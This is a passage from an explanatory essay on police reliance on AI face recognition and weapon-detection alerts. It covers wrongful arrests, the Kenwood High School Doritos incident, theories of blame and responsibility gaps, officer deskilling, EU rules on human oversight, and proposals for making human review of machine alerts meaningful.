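| Porcha Woodruff | Detroit, 2023 | She was eight months pregnant, unlike the suspect |
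| Trevis Williams | New York City, 2025 | He was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect |
| Jalil Richardson | North Carolina, on a Florida case | Time cards that put him at work, 400 miles away |
| Angela Lipps | Tennessee, 2025 | Travel and financial records, and a neck tattoo the suspect lacked |

None of these checks needed an expert in face recognition. Fortune's *Police continue to use facial recognition software* (2025) describes a *Washington Post* investigation that found the same problem at 15 police departments in 12 states. The departments had arrested people after matches without other evidence, and in most cases officers hadn't gathered basic information such as alibis.

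The Lipps case also shows that police can decline to act on a software match. Police in Fargo, North Dakota, used the match to get a warrant, and Lipps spent nearly six months in custody. According to her lawsuit, police in neighbouring West Fargo saw the same match and declined to seek charges because nobody had corroborated it. The match was the same, so the outcomes differed because of what each department required before acting.

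A written rule doesn't guarantee that officers will make the check. Police in Florence, Kentucky, had a policy that face recognition could provide leads but couldn't establish probable cause without further investigation. But a detective used a match to identify Alain Vizcay Osorio as the man who had tried to cash a bad cheque. Diario Judicial's *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana* reports that Osorio's head shape, haircut, features and skin tone were different from that man's. The detective swore he had found the photograph "using investigative tools" and that the men matched. A grand jury indicted Osorio, but prosecutors dropped the case after he showed he had been at work in Nebraska.

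In November 2026, a federal judge let Osorio's lawsuit proceed. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports the judge's view that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The ruling treats a detective who merely adopts a machine's answer as having failed to assess probable cause himself. The judge also denied the detective qualified immunity at this stage. The ruling doesn't decide whether Osorio's allegations are true, and other federal courts don't have to follow it.

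### The alert at Kenwood High School

On 20 October 2025, police in Baltimore County, Maryland, handcuffed 16-year-old Taki Allen at gunpoint outside his school. He had been holding a bag of Doritos. Software from the company Omnilert had flagged a possible gun in the school's camera images. The first people to review the alert corrected the mistake within two minutes.

Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the sequence:

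| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sent an alert |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a police department facilitator reviewed and cancelled it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first police officer arrived |

The principal didn't know the alert had been cancelled. The Baltimore Banner reports that, according to the state's inspector general for education, the principal opened the alert from a text message, watched the video and enlarged the picture. Doing this on a phone could make someone overlook the later cancellation message. The principal then tried to contact safety staff, and noticed the cancellation only after the police had cleared the school grounds.

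Fifteen people received the notification, ten of them in the police department. The school system says it sent alerts to staff outside the review team only "for awareness", but the principal could still set off a police response. The officers who arrived were responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. Tsui and Sottile report in *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun* that Allen said officers made him kneel and put his hands behind his back.

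It isn't clear what caused the false alert. Omnilert blamed the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image, while the inspector general said the software had reacted to the movement, position and angle of Allen's hand. Allen saw the picture and thought it looked like a bag of chips. The inspector general found no bias in the alert and said the software didn't consider race. Allen's grandfather still suspected racial bias, and also asked whether the principal would have reported white students, a question that can't be answered by examining the software.

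The reviewers in the central office don't seem to have deferred to the machine. The system had sent thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% required a call to the police. But the system let someone act on an alert after the reviewers had rejected it. A cancelled alert should have disappeared from the principal's phone or been marked as cancelled across the picture. Better still, the system could have withheld the alert from everyone else until the reviewers finished, although that would delay the response by a minute or two if the gun were real.

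### Who takes the blame?

School officials and Omnilert said the technology had worked as intended, according to The Baltimore Banner. The school system promised to retrain staff and remind them of the procedures. Training may well help, but the inspector general couldn't verify that administrators had received proper training, because nobody produced attendance records. The principal made a mistake, but other people had designed, bought and set up the system.

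The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls this kind of position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argues that the nearest human operator can similarly absorb the blame for a failure, even when they had little control over what went wrong, protecting the technology and the organisation behind it.

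One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand. They made serious mistakes, but automation had left them with little practice for that situation. Elish wants investigators to look at the whole system, including how it prepared the pilots to take over.

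A case in Reno may be an example of police deferring to a machine. In 2023 a casino's face-recognition system matched Jason Killinger to a man it had banned. Killinger was carrying several identity documents, including a driving licence with his photograph and a name different from the banned man's. The officer, Richard Jager, was new to the job and phoned his sergeant, who told him to make the arrest so that police could check Killinger's fingerprints. Jager speculated that Killinger might have an accomplice in the state's vehicle department. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* reports that Jager later took full responsibility in a deposition. But he testified that accepting such matches was department custom, and the department had no policy on the technology.

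Jager still deserves some blame, since he was holding good evidence of Killinger's identity. His sergeant and the department also deserve some for approving the arrest and allowing the practice. The Florence detective fits Elish's idea less well. He had weeks to investigate and a written policy directing him to do so, so people can blame him without pretending he was in control.

The opposite worry is that nobody will be to blame. The philosopher Andreas Matthias (2004) called this a responsibility gap. On a common view, a person is responsible for a harm only if she had some control over it and could have foreseen it. The developers of a machine that learns may not be able to predict what it will do in a particular case, and its user may not be able to control it. If the machine can't be responsible either, there may be no one who can fairly be held responsible for a harm it causes.

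None of the arrests described here clearly leaves such a gap, because somebody could have checked an alibi or read a driving licence. One could arise if a robot held a man while an operator had five seconds to object and only a score to judge by. Blaming the operator would then be unfair, but a police chief who chose that arrangement knew, or should have known, that the operator couldn't do the job. Most supposed gaps would probably shrink if investigators asked who decided to put the machine and the operator in that position.

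### Losing the skill to disagree

Joh's *The Consequences of Automating and Deskilling the Police* raises a longer-term problem. It compares the police to metalworkers whose machines take over the filing and then the thinking, so that the workers become machine operators and gradually lose their craft. Police work could change in a similar way because much of it is routine, such as traffic enforcement and paperwork. Software has also begun to identify suspicious people and places, which courts treat as part of an officer's expertise.

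This loss of skill would give courts less reason to defer to officers, and it would also weaken human review. A police force might justify a robot by saying that experienced officers will catch its mistakes, then use the robot so heavily that new officers never gain that experience.

Joh was making a prediction in 2019, and there is still little direct evidence about police. A medical study suggests the effect can be quick. Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without the AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma 28% of the time before the centres introduced it and 22% of the time afterwards. The study wasn't a randomised trial, so differences between the patients may explain some of the fall.

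Police forces could maintain officers' skills by having them regularly patrol and investigate without the robot. This would reduce the savings from using the robot, but it would also let the force compare police work with and without it.

### What European law requires

Article 11 of the EU's Law Enforcement Directive, adopted in 2016, requires member states to forbid police and other criminal justice authorities from making decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have an adverse legal effect on someone or significantly affect them. A law can authorise exceptions, but it must provide safeguards, including at least the right to obtain human intervention. The article also sets extra conditions for sensitive data, such as biometric data used to identify people, and forbids profiling that leads to discrimination based on such data.

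The word "solely" leaves room for evasion, because in every arrest described above a detective could say that he had made the decision. A 2023 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, on a similar provision in the EU's general data protection law, may make this harder. The court held that producing a credit score, as the German agency SCHUFA does, can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. If courts read Article 11 the same way, a robot's finding could count as the decision when officers almost always act on it.

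Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned the use of AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or on personality traits and characteristics. A robot couldn't lawfully mark a man as a likely thief just because of his age, address and debts. The ban doesn't cover AI that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts linked to the crime. A report that the woman at the market pocketed a jar is about an act, so it would probably fall outside the ban.

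Article 14 requires systems that the Act classes as high-risk to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard its output and stop it, and they should remain aware of automation bias. For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, two competent people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. However, EU or national law can exempt the police from the two-person rule as disproportionate.

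These oversight duties don't apply yet. An amending law postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, including several kinds of police work, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026). The list clearly includes remote face recognition, but it is less clear whether it covers a robot that only reports seeing someone pocket a jar.

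### Green's objection

Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, thinks people can't provide the oversight that rules of this kind rely on. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies from around the world. Some restricted decisions made without a human, some protected officials' discretion to depart from an algorithm, and others required human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that research gives little reason to expect people to oversee algorithms well in any of these ways. They struggle to judge when an algorithm is wrong, and their corrections can introduce new errors or bias.

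He also thinks the policies do harm, because a government can defend a faulty system by pointing to the human who checks it, and then blame that human when something goes wrong. He would instead require an agency to show, before using an algorithm, that an algorithm suits the decision and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public and its representatives would then review that evidence and could refuse to allow the algorithm.

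The trial with the doctors supports Green's view over the approach in Article 14. Making reviewers aware of automation bias is sensible, but those doctors had taken a course on AI and still did worse when given bad advice. The two-person rule is better, although it would help little if the second person saw the first person's answer or trusted the software just as much.

Green's pessimism fits some tasks better than others. A judge can't check a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, but an officer can check whether a suspect was at work in Nebraska. Human review has also stopped many mistakes at European borders, where software searches airline passengers' records for possible terrorists and serious criminals. In a 2022 judgment on the system, the EU's Court of Justice noted that individual human review had found at least five out of six people flagged in 2018 and 2019 to be incorrect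 matches. The reviewers were plainly willing to disagree with the software, though these figures don't measure how many mistakes they missed.

### What would make the review real?

Reviewers first need time, and the more alerts they get, the less time they have for each one. The imaginary theft detector described earlier produced 5,090 alerts for every 100,000 passers-by. At two minutes each, reviewing them would take about 170 hours. A force that couldn't pay for those hours would have to use the detector less or make it much more accurate. If a robot is holding someone and an officer hasn't approved the stop within the time limit, the robot should move aside and let the person leave.

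The reviewer needs evidence that doesn't come from the machine. She could watch the clip and write down what she sees before learning that the software called it theft. Someone could then ask the stallholder whether the woman had paid. Robert Williams was also wrongly arrested after a false match. After his case was settled, Detroit barred its officers from seeking an arrest warrant based only on a face-recognition lead and a photo line-up. Indiana has a similar protection in state law. These rules are stronger than a general instruction to be careful, because a judge can check whether the extra evidence exists.

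The officer reviewing a robot's alert has to be able to reject it in practice. Rejecting an alert should take no more effort than confirming it, and supervisors shouldn't mark officers down for rejecting one. The rejection must also reach everyone who could act on the alert, which didn't happen at Kenwood. Officers on the street need the same power to reject an alert, since they may learn something the reviewer couldn't see.

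Finally, the force needs to measure how often reviewers overrule the machine and how often they are right to. A low overrule rate by itself proves little, because accurate software gives people few mistakes to catch. Airports handle a similar problem by inserting fake weapons into the X-ray images that screeners check. A police force could mix staged false alerts into the real ones. If a reviewer confirmed a staged alert, the force would cancel it before an officer responded. If reviewers rejected 55 out of 100, the force would know that roughly 45% of similar mistakes were getting past them.

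A reviewer who rejected everything would score perfectly on that test, so it should also include staged alerts that are correct. The force should publish both results and compare them by the race of the person in the picture, since the judges in Kentucky used their discretion to benefit some people more than others.
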